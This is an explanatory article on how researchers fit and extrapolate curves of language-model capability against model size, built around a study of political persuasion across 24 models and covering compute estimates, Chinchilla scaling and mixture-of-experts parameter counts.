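# Diminishing returns to language model size: fitting curves to capability gains and extrapolating to trillion-parameter models

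## What it means for returns to model size to diminish

Returns to the size of a language model diminish when each increase in size improves the model less than the one before. A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large mathematical function, that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Larger models tend to perform better but cost more to train and run, so the people who build or regulate them want to know how much better a still larger model would be. Researchers usually estimate this by measuring an ability in models of many sizes, fitting a curve to the results, and extending the curve to a size nobody has tested.

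Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, had 24 language models write short messages on US policy issues and measured how far the messages moved readers' opinions. They then fitted a curve to the results and extended it to models of 3 and 30 trillion parameters, forecasting a small gain. How strong a claim this is depends on what "diminishing returns" means, and researchers use the phrase for claims of quite different strength.

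### Parameters, tokens and compute

A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and "model size" usually means their number, *N*. In pre-training, the long first phase of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a huge body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm shifts the parameters slightly towards values that would have made those predictions more accurate. *D* is the number of tokens the model processes in this phase.

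Training compute, *C*, is the number of arithmetic operations that pre-training takes. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derive a simple estimate of it. When a model processes one token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2*N* operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again, so the total comes to 6*N* operations per token, and over the whole of pre-training

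*C* ≈ 6*ND*.

A larger model does not always take more compute to train, because compute also depends on the amount of training text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) compare two models from their own laboratory, DeepMind. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which by the formula takes about 5.0 × 10²³ operations. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes about 5.9 × 10²³. With similar compute and a quarter of the parameters, Chinchilla scored more than 7 points higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Fitting a curve to parameter count alone therefore involves an unstated assumption about how much text the models were trained on.

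The formula as it stands applies to a dense model, one that uses all its parameters for every token. Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts, in which a small router picks a few of many parallel blocks, the "experts", to process each token. Such a model has both a total parameter count and a smaller count of active parameters, the ones used for a given token. Mixtral 8x7B, the example in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), has 47 billion total parameters but only about 13 billion active ones, because its router picks two experts out of eight. Memory use depends on the total count, while compute depends on the active count. *Kimi K2* (2025), the developers' report on the Chinese open model of that name, lists 1 trillion total parameters, 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens. With the active count, 6*ND* comes to about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Using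 the total count instead would overstate the compute by a factor of about 31.

After pre-training, developers shape how the model behaves through post-training, for example by training it to follow instructions. Post-training can change a model's behavior without changing its size, so a fair comparison across sizes has to keep it equal. Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned each of their open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on the same set of instructions and answers. The two commercial models in the sample, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, had whatever post-training their developers gave them.

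### Reading a logarithmic axis

The smallest model in the persuasion study has 70 million parameters. The true sizes of the largest models are secret, so the researchers assumed 300 billion for them. On a linear axis, most of the models would be bunched together near the left edge. Researchers therefore plot size on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters is as long as the step from 100 billion to 1 trillion.

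The same data can look different depending on the choice of axis. Hackenburg and colleagues plot one fitted curve both ways. On a logarithmic axis it is a straight line that rises steadily across the whole plot, while on a linear axis it rises sharply and then appears nearly flat. A reader who sees only the second plot could easily mistake it for evidence of a limit.

Distance on the logarithmic axis is also a fair measure of how far an extrapolation reaches. The researchers tested models from 70 million to 300 billion parameters, a range of about 3.6 tenfold steps. Forecasting to 30 trillion parameters adds two more steps, which extends the curve by over half the width of the tested range.

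### Three claims under one name

The weakest claim is that each *added parameter* improves performance less than the one before. A stronger claim is that each *tenfold increase* in parameters improves performance less than the previous tenfold increase. An even stronger claim is that performance approaches a *ceiling* that it would never pass, however large the model became.

A log-linear curve, which is a straight line when model size is plotted on a logarithmic axis, satisfies only the weakest of these definitions. For example, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that persuasive effect rises by 1.26 percentage points for each unit of the natural logarithm of parameter count. Persuasive effect is the difference in average agreement between people who read a message and a control group who did not. A tenfold increase in parameter count is 2.3 such units, so it adds about 2.9 points.

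| Increase in size | Gain from this step (points) | Gain per added billion parameters (points) | Total gain since 1 billion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion to 10 billion | 2.9 | 0.32 | 2.9 |
| 10 billion to 100 billion | 2.9 | 0.032 | 5.8 |
| 100 billion to 1 trillion | 2.9 | 0.0032 | 8.7 |
| 1 trillion to 10 trillion | 2.9 | 0.00032 | 11.6 |

Each tenfold increase in model size adds the same gain, so the gain per added billion parameters falls by a factor of ten each time. The curve has no upper limit, although agreement is measured on a scale from 0 to 100. At this slope, a gain of 50 points would take about seventeen tenfold increases, far more than anyone could build, so the top of the scale does not usefully limit the forecast.

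A steadily rising curve with a ceiling must eventually gain less from each tenfold increase in model size, but shrinking gains do not imply a ceiling. If successive tenfold increases add 2, 1, ½ and ¼ points, each gain half the last, the total never passes 4. If they instead add 2, 1, ⅔ and ½ points, with the *n*th increase adding 2/*n*, the gains still shrink, but the total eventually passes any number. The two series are identical for the first two steps, and after three their totals differ by a sixth of a point, which is too little for any opinion experiment to detect reliably. Even if there is a ceiling, it is reassuring only if it is close to what current models already achieve.

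All three claims appear in the persuasion paper. Hackenburg and colleagues first infer diminishing returns from the log-linear fit, and add that leading models are only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. The fit gives little support to "only slightly", since its slope implies that a tenfold difference in size is worth 2.9 points, half of the 5.77 points by which an average-sized model in their sample moved its readers. Their direct comparisons support it better, because some models of 7 to 13 billion parameters persuaded about as well as the leading ones. They then report that a log-logistic curve, an S-shape that levels off, fits best and implies "sharper" diminishing returns, meaning that the gain from each tenfold increase in size eventually shrinks. Finally, they suggest that persuasion by single messages may soon reach an "effective ceiling".

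These claims lead to very different predictions. Under the log-logistic curve, a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than 1 point more persuasive than one with 300 billion, and a model with 30 trillion would be 1.25 points more persuasive than the 300-billion model. Under the log-linear slope, the gains would be 2.9 and 5.8 points.

### From prediction loss to scores on tasks

Researchers first fitted such curves to prediction error. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) traces the practice to a 1994 paper by Cortes and colleagues that related a network's test error to the amount of training data. Work in 2017 and 2019 extended the pattern over many orders of magnitude and to model size. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) made these "scaling laws" standard in language modelling, though they gave different advice on how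 to divide compute between parameters and text. Others then fitted curves to scores on particular tasks.

Kaplan and Hoffmann measured loss, a penalty that grows as the model assigns less probability to the token that actually comes next. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss follows a power law, a curve in which size is raised to a fixed exponent. As long as training text is plentiful, doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95. Their constants give a loss of about 2.38 for 1 billion parameters, 1.99 for 10 billion and 1.67 for 100 billion. The last two figures are extrapolations, as their largest model had 1.5 billion parameters. The first tenfold increase lowers loss by 0.38 and the second by 0.32, so the absolute gain shrinks, although the proportional gain stays at 16 percent.

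Loss also has a floor. Kaplan and colleagues noted that their trend had to flatten before it reached zero, and Hoffmann and colleagues built the floor into their formula:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β.

Here *E* is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because text itself is unpredictable. The middle term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the last term is the loss added by too little training. If a developer adds parameters without adding training text, only the middle term shrinks, and loss settles at *E* + *B*/*D*^β, which is above the true floor of *E*. Kaplan and colleagues also call this diminishing returns, but a shortage of data causes it, and more text would relieve it. A flattening curve over model size is not enough to tell which kind of limit is at work.

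Unlike loss, which falls as models grow, a capability score rises, and it may have a maximum, such as 100 percent of test questions answered correctly. The curve may level off below that maximum. If the score measures persuasion, for example, readers may stop changing their minds long before full agreement. Task scores are also harder to predict than loss. Caballero and colleagues point out that they sometimes stay flat and then climb abruptly, or get worse before they improve, which a simple power law cannot represent. No settled theory predicts which shape to expect. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) acknowledges that even for loss, researchers do not know why the power law holds. The curves are observed regularities, so they are less reliable outside the range of the observations.

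### Why researchers extrapolate anyway

Developers can usually afford to train a very large model only once, so they have to choose its size and training text in advance by extrapolating from cheaper runs. Chinchilla is evidence that this can work. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted curves to more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters and concluded that Gopher's compute would be better used on a model a quarter of the size with about four times the text. They trained that model, Chinchilla, and it outperformed Gopher.

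The other motive is to anticipate risks. AI companies have begun to write frameworks for forecasting dangerous abilities, including persuasion, and a forecast made before a model exists leaves time to prepare. Forecasts are especially needed for persuasion because there is no automatic test for it, so researchers have to recruit thousands of people and measure their opinions again for each new set of models.

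In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones, according to its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026). Its total count is close to the 3 trillion parameters in the persuasion forecast, but its active count is within the range that the 2024 experiment had already covered. Its developers also estimate that it uses scale about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2 because of better architecture and training, so a curve fitted to one generation of models may underestimate the next.

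To forecast what a model of that size could do, a researcher works through these steps:

1. Collect measurements of the capability from models that span a wide range of sizes.
2. Choose the measure of scale: total parameters, active parameters or training compute.
3. Choose the outcome measure, and settle whether it has a natural top or bottom.
4. Pick several candidate curves and fit each of them to the same data.
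5. Compare how well they fit, then read each one at the larger size.
6. State the whole range of predictions that the data allow, including those from curves that fit almost as well as the best.
7. Find out what produced the gains among the tested models, and check whether it can go on producing them.
8. Test the forecast on larger models when they become available.

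## Collecting the data: persuasion measured across 24 models

To fit a curve of persuasion against model size, researchers need models that differ widely in size and as little as possible in everything else. They can rarely train such a set themselves, so they use already released models, which also differ in training text, design and post-training. Measuring persuasion takes thousands of readers, because opinions on a political question vary far more from person to person than a short message could shift them.

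Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 25,982 US adults. Their data are quite good for estimating how persuasiveness changes with model size within the tested range, but they are sparsest among the largest models, where data matter most for forecasting.

### Choosing and tuning the models

Twenty-two of the 24 models are open-weight and belong to five families. A family is a group of models that one developer has released in several sizes, usually with similar training text and design, so its members differ mainly in size. *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the same study, lists every model in the sample. The open-weight models are eight Pythia (70 million to 12 billion parameters), six Qwen1.5 (500 million to 72 billion), three Yi (6 to 34 billion), three Llama 2 (7 to 70 billion) and two Falcon (7 and 40 billion).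 The other two are Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, which were state-of-the-art commercial systems in early 2024.

The researchers started from base models, which have only been pre-trained. A base model continues whatever text it receives and does not reliably follow instructions. Developers often release a tuned version too, but seldom explain exactly what they tuned it on, so the researchers did the tuning themselves. They trained all 22 base models on the same 10,000 examples from GPT-4 Alpaca, a public collection of instructions paired with model answers, after removing examples in which the answer was a refusal or mentioned being an AI. They wanted the models to comply with a request to persuade, but did not try to make any of them especially persuasive.

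Such light tuning might have held the models back, so the researchers ran a pilot with 2,325 participants. They tuned one model, Llama 2 7B, on each of three public datasets and compared the results with the version tuned by its developer, Meta. The four versions did not differ significantly in persuasiveness, and the researchers concluded that 10,000 public examples were enough to match Meta's own tuning. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because with fewer than 600 readers for each version, the pilot could easily have missed a gap of 2 or 3 points, about what a tenfold increase in model size brings. It also tested only one size of model.

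### Messages and readers

Each model wrote three messages on each of ten policy issues, for a total of 720. The three came from slightly different requests for an argument of about 200 words, because small changes in wording can change what a model writes. The messages argued for positions such as a work requirement for Medicaid, tighter restrictions at the US border and the abolition of the electoral college.

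The researchers took these positions from an earlier persuasion experiment. It had shown that messages could move people on the ten issues, and that neither Democrats nor Republicans started, on average, near either end of the scale. Starting positions matter for a size curve because if readers start at 95 on a scale of 100, no message can raise their score by more than 5 points, and the curve will flatten for a reason unrelated to the models. The same experiment supplied one human-written message for each issue as a benchmark.

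The study recruited participants between 9 April and 17 May 2024 through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. Each person considered a single issue. Participants were randomly assigned, with 75 percent reading a message from a language model, 5 percent reading a human-written message and 20 percent forming a control group that read nothing. All of them then answered four questions, on a scale from 0 to 100, about how much they agreed with a position on their issue.

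The researchers sorted the models into four size bins. The draw gave each bin an equal share of readers and divided that share equally among the bin's models, so models in bins with more models got fewer readers on average. The expected numbers of readers below are calculated from these shares.

| Size bin | Models | Parameters | Readers per model | Readers per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 14 | 70 million to 7 billion | about 350 | about 12 |
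| Medium | 6 | 9 to 40 billion | about 810 | about 27 |
| Large | 2 | 70 and 72 billion | about 2,400 | about 81 |
| Extra-large | 2 | undisclosed, assumed 300 billion | about 2,400 | about 81 |

An equal split would have given each of the 24 models about 810 readers. The bins instead gave each of the four largest models three times as many, and each of the 14 smallest less than half as many. This suits curve fitting because the errors of the 14 small models partly cancel out, while only four models provide data at the upper end.

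If individual answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, the average for a small model has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the average for one of the four largest models has a standard error of about 0.6. For a single message from a small model, read by a dozen people, the standard error is almost 9 points. This is larger than the effect of a typical message, so the analysis has to pool messages.

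Participants were assigned messages at random, so the readers of one model's messages resemble the readers of another's. A difference in their average agreement therefore reflects the messages, apart from sampling error. Dropouts could undo this balance if one kind of message drove more people away, but only 188 people quit after passing an attention check. The dropout rate was highest for Pythia-70M, the smallest model, at 2.17 percent (eight people).

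The experiment measures how persuasive each model's messages are, but randomly assigning readers does not isolate the effect of model size. A model with 70 billion parameters differs from one with 70 million in more than its parameter count. Attributing differences in persuasiveness to size therefore requires a further assumption, which the model families and identical tuning make more plausible but do not prove.

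### From single messages to a slope

The researchers preregistered their two-stage main analysis, so they could not try many curves and then present the most striking one as their plan.

In the first stage, the researchers estimated a separate effect for each message, using a regression on each issue to compare the people who had read the message with the control group. The regression adjusted for party, ideology and political knowledge. People's politics predict much of their opinion on any issue, so this adjustment makes the estimates less noisy. All 72 model-written messages on an issue share one control group of roughly 520 people. If that group were 1 point more favorable than the public it represents, all 72 effects would come out 1 point too low. The researchers therefore recorded how the errors are correlated, as well as how large each error is likely to be.

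In the second stage, they combined the 720 estimates in a random-effects meta-analysis. A meta-analysis pools many estimates and gives more weight to the precise ones. "Random effects" means that it also allows the true effects to differ from one another, and estimates by how much. In simplified notation the model is

effect = 5.77 + 1.26*x* + *a* + *bx* + *m* + *u* + *e*.

Here *x* is the natural logarithm of the model's parameter count, minus an average value. The intercept, 5.77, is the expected effect in percentage points when *x* is zero, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.07 to 7.48. The slope is 1.26, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.87. The term *e* is the error from having a limited number of readers. The other four letters are the random effects. The analysis treats each as a draw from a bell curve centered on zero and estimates the curve's width.

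| Term | What it captures | Standard deviation (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u* | differences between messages that model and issue do not explain | 3.42 | 2.86 to 3.98 |
| *m* | differences between models of the same size | 0.98 | 0.11 to 1.77 |
| *a* | differences between issues in how far messages move people | 2.32 | 1.21 to 4.41 |
| *b* | differences between issues in the slope | 0.87 | 0.52 to 1.56 |

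The spread between messages is the largest of the four. At 3.42 points, it exceeds the gain from a tenfold increase in model size, so a message from a small model will often be more persuasive than one from a much larger model. Averaging over a model's 30 messages reduces this source of error to about 0.6 points.

The spread between models matters most for a size curve. Two models with the same number of parameters can differ in persuasiveness because of their training text or design, and *m* measures how much. At the estimated slope, one standard deviation of *m* has about the same effect as making a model 2.2 times larger. The interval for this spread is wide because it is estimated from only 24 models.

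The two issue terms let both the persuasiveness of messages and the effect of model size vary from issue to issue. The researchers estimated a correlation of 0.35 between the two, which would mean that size matters more on issues where messages are already more persuasive. But the interval runs from −0.43 to 0.86, so the correlation could be positive or negative. With only ten issues, a standard deviation of 0.87 in the slope across issues gives the average slope a standard error of about 0.28, close to the total of about 0.31 implied by the reported interval. Most of the uncertainty about the slope therefore comes from the small number of issues, and recruiting more readers would hardly have reduced it.

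These terms make the width of the interval reflect the actual evidence about size, which consists of 24 models on ten issues. An analysis without them would have treated each of nearly 26,000 readers as independent evidence about size.

### Reading the slope and the intercept

At the estimated slope, a tenfold increase in model size adds 2.90 points of persuasive effect, and a doubling adds 0.87. The confidence interval for the tenfold gain runs from 1.5 to 4.3 points. The data therefore show fairly clearly that larger models in this range persuade better, but the size of the gain is uncertain by a factor of almost three.

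The intercept is harder to interpret. Hackenburg and colleagues describe 5.77 as the effect of a model of average size in their sample, which they give as 37.9 billion parameters. That is the ordinary mean of the 24 sizes if the two commercial models count as 300 billion each. But they centered the *logarithm* of size, which is usually done by subtracting the mean of the logarithms. In that case, *x* = 0 would correspond to the geometric mean of the sizes, which is only about 6.2 billion because a few very large models raise the ordinary mean much more than the geometric one.

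The choice shifts the whole line by about 2.3 points. At 300 billion parameters, the line gives an effect of 8.4 points if 5.77 belongs to a model of 37.9 billion parameters, and 10.7 if it belongs to a model of 6.2 billion. The line's values for small models slightly favor 6.2 billion. With the center at 37.9 billion, the line falls below zero for every model under about 390 million parameters, which would mean that their messages moved readers away from the position argued. With the center at 6.2 billion, it reaches zero at about 64 million, just below the smallest model tested. This is not decisive, because a straight line may fit small models badly, and an incoherent message could conceivably move readers away.

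The forecast does not depend on the answer, because the gain from one size to another is the slope times the difference in the logarithms of the sizes, and the center cancels out. The line is therefore safe to use for differences between sizes, but not for absolute levels. The human-written messages are a better reference for absolute comparisons, and none of the 24 models was significantly more persuasive than those messages.

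In the preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues called the straight line on a logarithmic axis a "log scaling law". They also wrote that a ceiling on persuasion was "imminent", although a log-linear curve has no ceiling. They based that claim mainly on a separate finding, that the leading models already wrote coherent messages on the assigned topic every time. The published version has the same data and estimates, but its title no longer includes "law". In the abstract, they changed their claim that further scaling "will not" much increase persuasiveness to "may not". The weaker wording suits the evidence better, since a good fit across 24 models does not establish that the line continues beyond them.

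### Checks on the result

To check whether the trend was curved rather than straight, the researchers refitted the meta-analysis with a quadratic term, the square of the logarithm of model size, and then with a cubic term as well. A negative quadratic term would suggest that each tenfold increase in size brought a smaller gain than the last. Neither term was a significant predictor, so the log-linear curve was adequate for the tested range, although the test could have missed a gentle bend near the top. The log-logistic curve fitted somewhat better, but it came from a later comparison that the researchers had not preregistered.

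Differences between model families could also have produced the slope. Three of the four models below 1 billion parameters are Pythia models, so if Pythia models were less persuasive for some reason unrelated to size, the small end of the curve would be too low and the slope too steep. Adding a term for each family removes such differences by comparing models within the same family, and the main result held. However, this check may support the slope only up to 72 billion parameters, which matters for forecasting. The two commercial models share one assumed size, so if they had their own family term, as they have their own color in the researchers' plots, they could contribute nothing to the slope within families.

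The researchers also repeated the analysis without Pythia-70M. Its messages were often off-topic or incoherent, and readers were much more likely to recognize them as AI-written. One such model at the far end of a logarithmic axis can tilt a fitted line considerably, but the result held without it. It also held when the researchers assumed that the commercial models had 1 trillion parameters or more.

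The sample of readers leaned liberal, Democratic and female. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that this would most likely raise or lower all the effects together without changing the shape of the curve. That is a reasonable assumption, but the slope differs between issues and might also differ between audiences.

### Few models at the top of the range

These checks apply only to the range of model sizes tested. A forecast extrapolates from the upper end of that range, where the data are sparse. Of the 24 models, eleven have between 1 and 10 billion parameters, seven have between 10 and 100 billion, and only the two commercial models are larger. Those two are assumed to have 300 billion parameters, and the next largest model has 72 billion.

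This has little effect on the estimated slope, because models of every size help to determine it. In a straight-line fit to these 24 sizes, adding a full point to the effects of both commercial models would raise the slope by only about 0.1. Judging whether the curve is starting to level off depends much more on how the commercial pair compares with the two models of 70 and 72 billion parameters. The commercial pair should be about 1.8 points more persuasive if the estimated slope holds, and equally persuasive if the curve has already gone flat. But models of the same size vary with a standard deviation of about 1 point, so the difference between two pairs would also vary by about 1 point depending on which models were chosen. Sampling error and variation between individual messages add to that. Four models are too few to reliably distinguish a difference of 1.8 points from no difference,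 and recruiting more readers would not solve the problem, because it would not add any models.

The commercial models also differ from all the others in their post-training. Hackenburg and colleagues consider whether this made the two models less persuasive, in which case the study would understate the returns to size. They find this unlikely, because training a model to persuade badly would probably damage its writing in general, and because both models complied with every request for a political message. It is at least as plausible that the study overstates the returns to size, because commercial post-training is far more extensive than 10,000 public examples and may have made the two models better writers than their size alone would have. Better tuning could then hide a real leveling-off. That possibility is more of a concern because Hackenburg (2025) later reported, in *The Levers of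 Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, that post-training and prompting raised persuasiveness more than model scale did.

A dataset built for forecasting would need several open-weight models above 100 billion parameters, tuned the same way as the smaller ones. Measuring them as precisely as the largest models in this study would require about 2,400 more readers per model.

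## Choosing the measure of scale: parameters, active parameters or compute

A gain of 2.9 points for each tenfold increase in scale is hard to interpret without knowing whether "scale" means total parameters, active parameters or training compute, because a model can be very large by one measure and only mid-sized by another. Hackenburg and colleagues defined size as the number of active parameters. Their 22 open-weight models are all dense, so the active and total counts are the same. For most of the large models released since, the total is at least ten times the active count.

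### What each axis holds fixed

Extrapolating a curve over parameter count means assuming that other factors, especially the amount of training text, stay as they were among the tested models. Training compute is *C* ≈ 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. A model with ten times the parameters therefore takes ten times the compute if the amount of text stays the same, and 100 times if it grows in proportion.

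The same ambiguity appears when a forecaster starts from a compute budget. If a developer has 100 times more compute than before, the log-linear slope from the persuasion study gives quite different forecasts depending on how the developer uses that compute.

| Use of 100 times the compute | Parameters | Training tokens | Forecast gain in persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on parameters | × 100 | unchanged | 5.8 points |
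| Equally on both | × 10 | × 10 | 2.9 points, plus any gain from the extra text |
| All on text | unchanged | × 100 | only the gain from the extra text |

A curve over compute avoids this problem, but it treats all ways of using the same amount of compute as equivalent. It therefore holds for future models only if their developers divide compute between parameters and training text about as well as earlier developers did. Hackenburg's later study of conversational persuasion measures scale by compute.

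In the persuasion data, the amount of training text differs between model families. The Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens each and the Llama 2 models on 2 trillion. Llama 2 7B therefore took nearly seven times as much compute to train as Pythia-6.9B, although the two have almost the same number of parameters. Since most of the Pythia models are small, some of the measured slope could reflect their smaller amount of training text. The check with a term for each family makes it unlikely that this explains the whole slope.

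Hackenburg and colleagues also tried the number of training tokens as a measure of scale and found that it predicted persuasiveness far less well. This is only weak evidence that the amount of training text matters little, because token counts hardly vary within a model family. Across the open models, they span roughly a factor of ten, while parameter counts span a factor of a thousand.

### How Chinchilla overturned the advice on size

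Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best parameter count grows as the 0.73 power of the compute budget. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore make the model about 5.4 times larger but train it on only about 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that parameters and text should each grow as a power of compute near 0.5, or about 3.2 times for the same tenfold increase. If compute grows a thousandfold, the best model is about 155 times larger under the first estimate and about 32 times larger under the second.

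Gopher had about one training token per parameter, in line with the older advice, while the smaller Chinchilla had 20. The loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues shows what Gopher was short of. With the constants they fitted (*E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28), it gives these values:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Loss added by having too few parameters | 0.05 | 0.08 |
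| Loss added by too little training text | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Total predicted loss, including *E* | 1.99 | 1.94 |

The shortage of text raised Gopher's loss about five times as much as the shortage of parameters did. By the same formula, ten times the parameters with the same text would have lowered its loss by only 0.03, while ten times as much of both would have lowered it by 0.15. Other large models of the period were trained on similar amounts of text. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, also had about 300 billion tokens. A curve fitted to such models against parameter count would therefore flatten at the largest sizes for lack of text.

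Hoffmann and colleagues pointed to the training schedule to explain why their results differed so much from those of Kaplan and colleagues. Training usually ends with progressively smaller adjustments to the parameters, which lowers the loss. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models, so the loss they measured partway through a long run was higher than it would have been at the end of a run planned to stop at that point. This raised the measured loss most for the runs that used the least compute, which changed the slope of the trend.

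Later researchers mostly attribute the discrepancy to other details. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the older result, then removed the discrepancy by counting the compute used by the model's last layer, changing the length of the warm-up phase at the start of training, and tuning the training algorithm separately for each model size. They found that the schedule Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed was not essential. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) attribute much of the gap to Kaplan and colleagues' decision to leave out the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers the network can process, and to their use of small models, where embeddings make up a large share of the total.

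Such details matter for any size curve, because an error that mainly affects the small models tilts the whole line and grows with extrapolation. How parameters are counted matters in the persuasion data too. Leaving out embeddings reduces Pythia-70M to about 19 million parameters but hardly changes the count for a 70-billion-parameter model. The smallest model would shift left by more than half an order of magnitude, while the largest ones would barely move.

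Newer studies support the revision, but not a fixed ratio of text to parameters. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company Ant Group, estimates that for dense models the best size grows as the 0.54 power of compute and the best amount of text as the 0.46 power. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained about 1,000 models for *Predictable Scale* and found that 20 tokens per parameter is about right only for budgets of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations. Above that, the best ratio keeps rising. They argue that the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues misses this because it assumes that extra text lowers the loss equally fast for models of every size. If developers follow the rising ratio, ten times the parameters will take more than 100 times the compute.

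Developers may not have enough text to make full use of their growing compute. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) reports that compute is growing much faster than the supply of high-quality human text. Developers can train on the same text several times, but a large model then starts to fit the peculiarities of that text, and the penalty for repetition grows with parameter count. Baron and colleagues applied an earlier recipe to a fixed set of 100 million tokens and found it predicted that the best achievable loss would eventually rise as compute grew. Better training settings, and averaging the predictions of several separately trained models, kept the loss falling. Their models had fewer than 400 million parameters, so the size of the problem for very large models is uncertain.

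This is a serious problem for the forecast to 30 trillion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, a dense model of that size would need 600 trillion tokens, almost 40 times the 15.5 trillion used for Kimi K2. If it were trained on the same amount of text as Kimi K2, it would have about half a token per parameter, even less than Gopher. Every open-weight model in the persuasion study had more than 20, so the study has no data on how a model with so few tokens per parameter would perform.

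### Total or active parameters

On 6 October 2026 the French company Mistral announced Large 4, a mixture-of-experts model. Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026) reports that the model's technical documentation lists 1.05 trillion total parameters, of which 49 billion are active. Measured by active parameters, Large 4 is smaller than the largest open-weight model in the persuasion study, so predicting its persuasiveness is an interpolation. The prediction becomes an extrapolation if we use total parameters, because Large 4 is then 3.5 times as large as the largest model in the study, even if the two commercial models have 300 billion parameters.

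The log-linear slope turns this difference into

1.26 × ln(1,050/49) ≈ 3.9 percentage points.

Across the slope's confidence interval, that difference ranges from 2.0 to 5.7 points. The central figure is larger than the gain from a tenfold increase in size, and it comes entirely from the choice of which parameters to count. The choice also affects how fast models appear to grow. Mistral (2025) lists the previous model, Large 3, with 675 billion total parameters and 41 billion active ones. Large 4 is 56 percent larger in total parameters but only 20 percent larger in active ones, which corresponds to a gain of 0.6 or 0.2 points on the same slope.

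The persuasion data cannot show whether total or active parameters are the better measure, because the two counts could differ only for the two commercial models, and their developers have not published either count.

The evidence is better for loss. Tian and colleagues trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters and concluded that neither total nor active parameter count reliably predicts performance by itself. They instead measure "efficiency leverage", the compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss divided by the compute a mixture of experts needs to reach it. Leverage depends mainly on the activation ratio, the share of experts that process each token, and increases as a power law as that share falls. Leverage also rises with the compute budget, so measurements on small models may be too low for large ones. Expert size matters too, and sizes in a middle range give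 the best results.

To test their formula, Tian and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, on the same 1 trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower loss and did slightly better on a set of tasks, with less than a seventh of the compute. It therefore performed like a dense model with about 7 times its active parameter count, or 35 percent of its total count. This ratio does not hold for every model. Tian and colleagues also cite DeepSeekMoE, which has 16 billion total and 2.8 billion active parameters and performs about as well as a dense model with 7 billion, only 2.5 times its active count.

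About 4.7 percent of Large 4's parameters are active, close to the 4.9 percent in the Ant Group's test model. If Large 4 also had the same leverage, it would correspond to a dense model of roughly 350 billion parameters. The log-linear slope then gives three forecasts for its persuasiveness relative to a dense model of 300 billion parameters.

| Measure of size | Size of Large 4 | Persuasive effect compared with a 300-billion model |
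|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 49 billion | 2.3 points lower |
| Rough dense equivalent | 350 billion | 0.2 points higher |
| Total parameters | 1.05 trillion | 1.6 points higher |

The middle row is the most reasonable, but it is only a rough guide. Mistral's design may differ from the Ant Group's in ways that change the leverage, and two models with the same loss don't necessarily write equally persuasive messages.

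Evidence from larger models comes from the same developers. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) describes their Ling 2.0 series, which reaches 1 trillion parameters. In each model, the router picks eight of 256 experts per token and one additional expert is always active, so the activation ratio is 9 out of 257, or 3.5 percent. The formula predicts more than sevenfold leverage for this design, and the developers report that the Ling 2.0 series confirmed it. An independent test would be stronger evidence, especially for the largest models, where training a dense model for comparison would be extremely expensive.

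The persuasion study measures size by active parameters, so its forecast for 3 trillion parameters applies only to a model with 3 trillion *active* parameters. The release of Kimi K3 therefore does not test that forecast.

### Guessing the sizes of closed models

Hackenburg and colleagues assumed that GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus each have 300 billion parameters, which they call a conservative lower bound. In the published paper, they also repeated their comparison of curves with both models at 1.7 trillion. This increased the advantage of the two S-shaped curves, logistic and log-logistic, over the alternatives to between 15 and 25 points of AIC, a score that rewards fit and penalizes extra curve parameters. With the models at 300 billion, the log-logistic curve had led the log-linear one by about 9 points. The researchers concluded that their result was robust to the assumed size.

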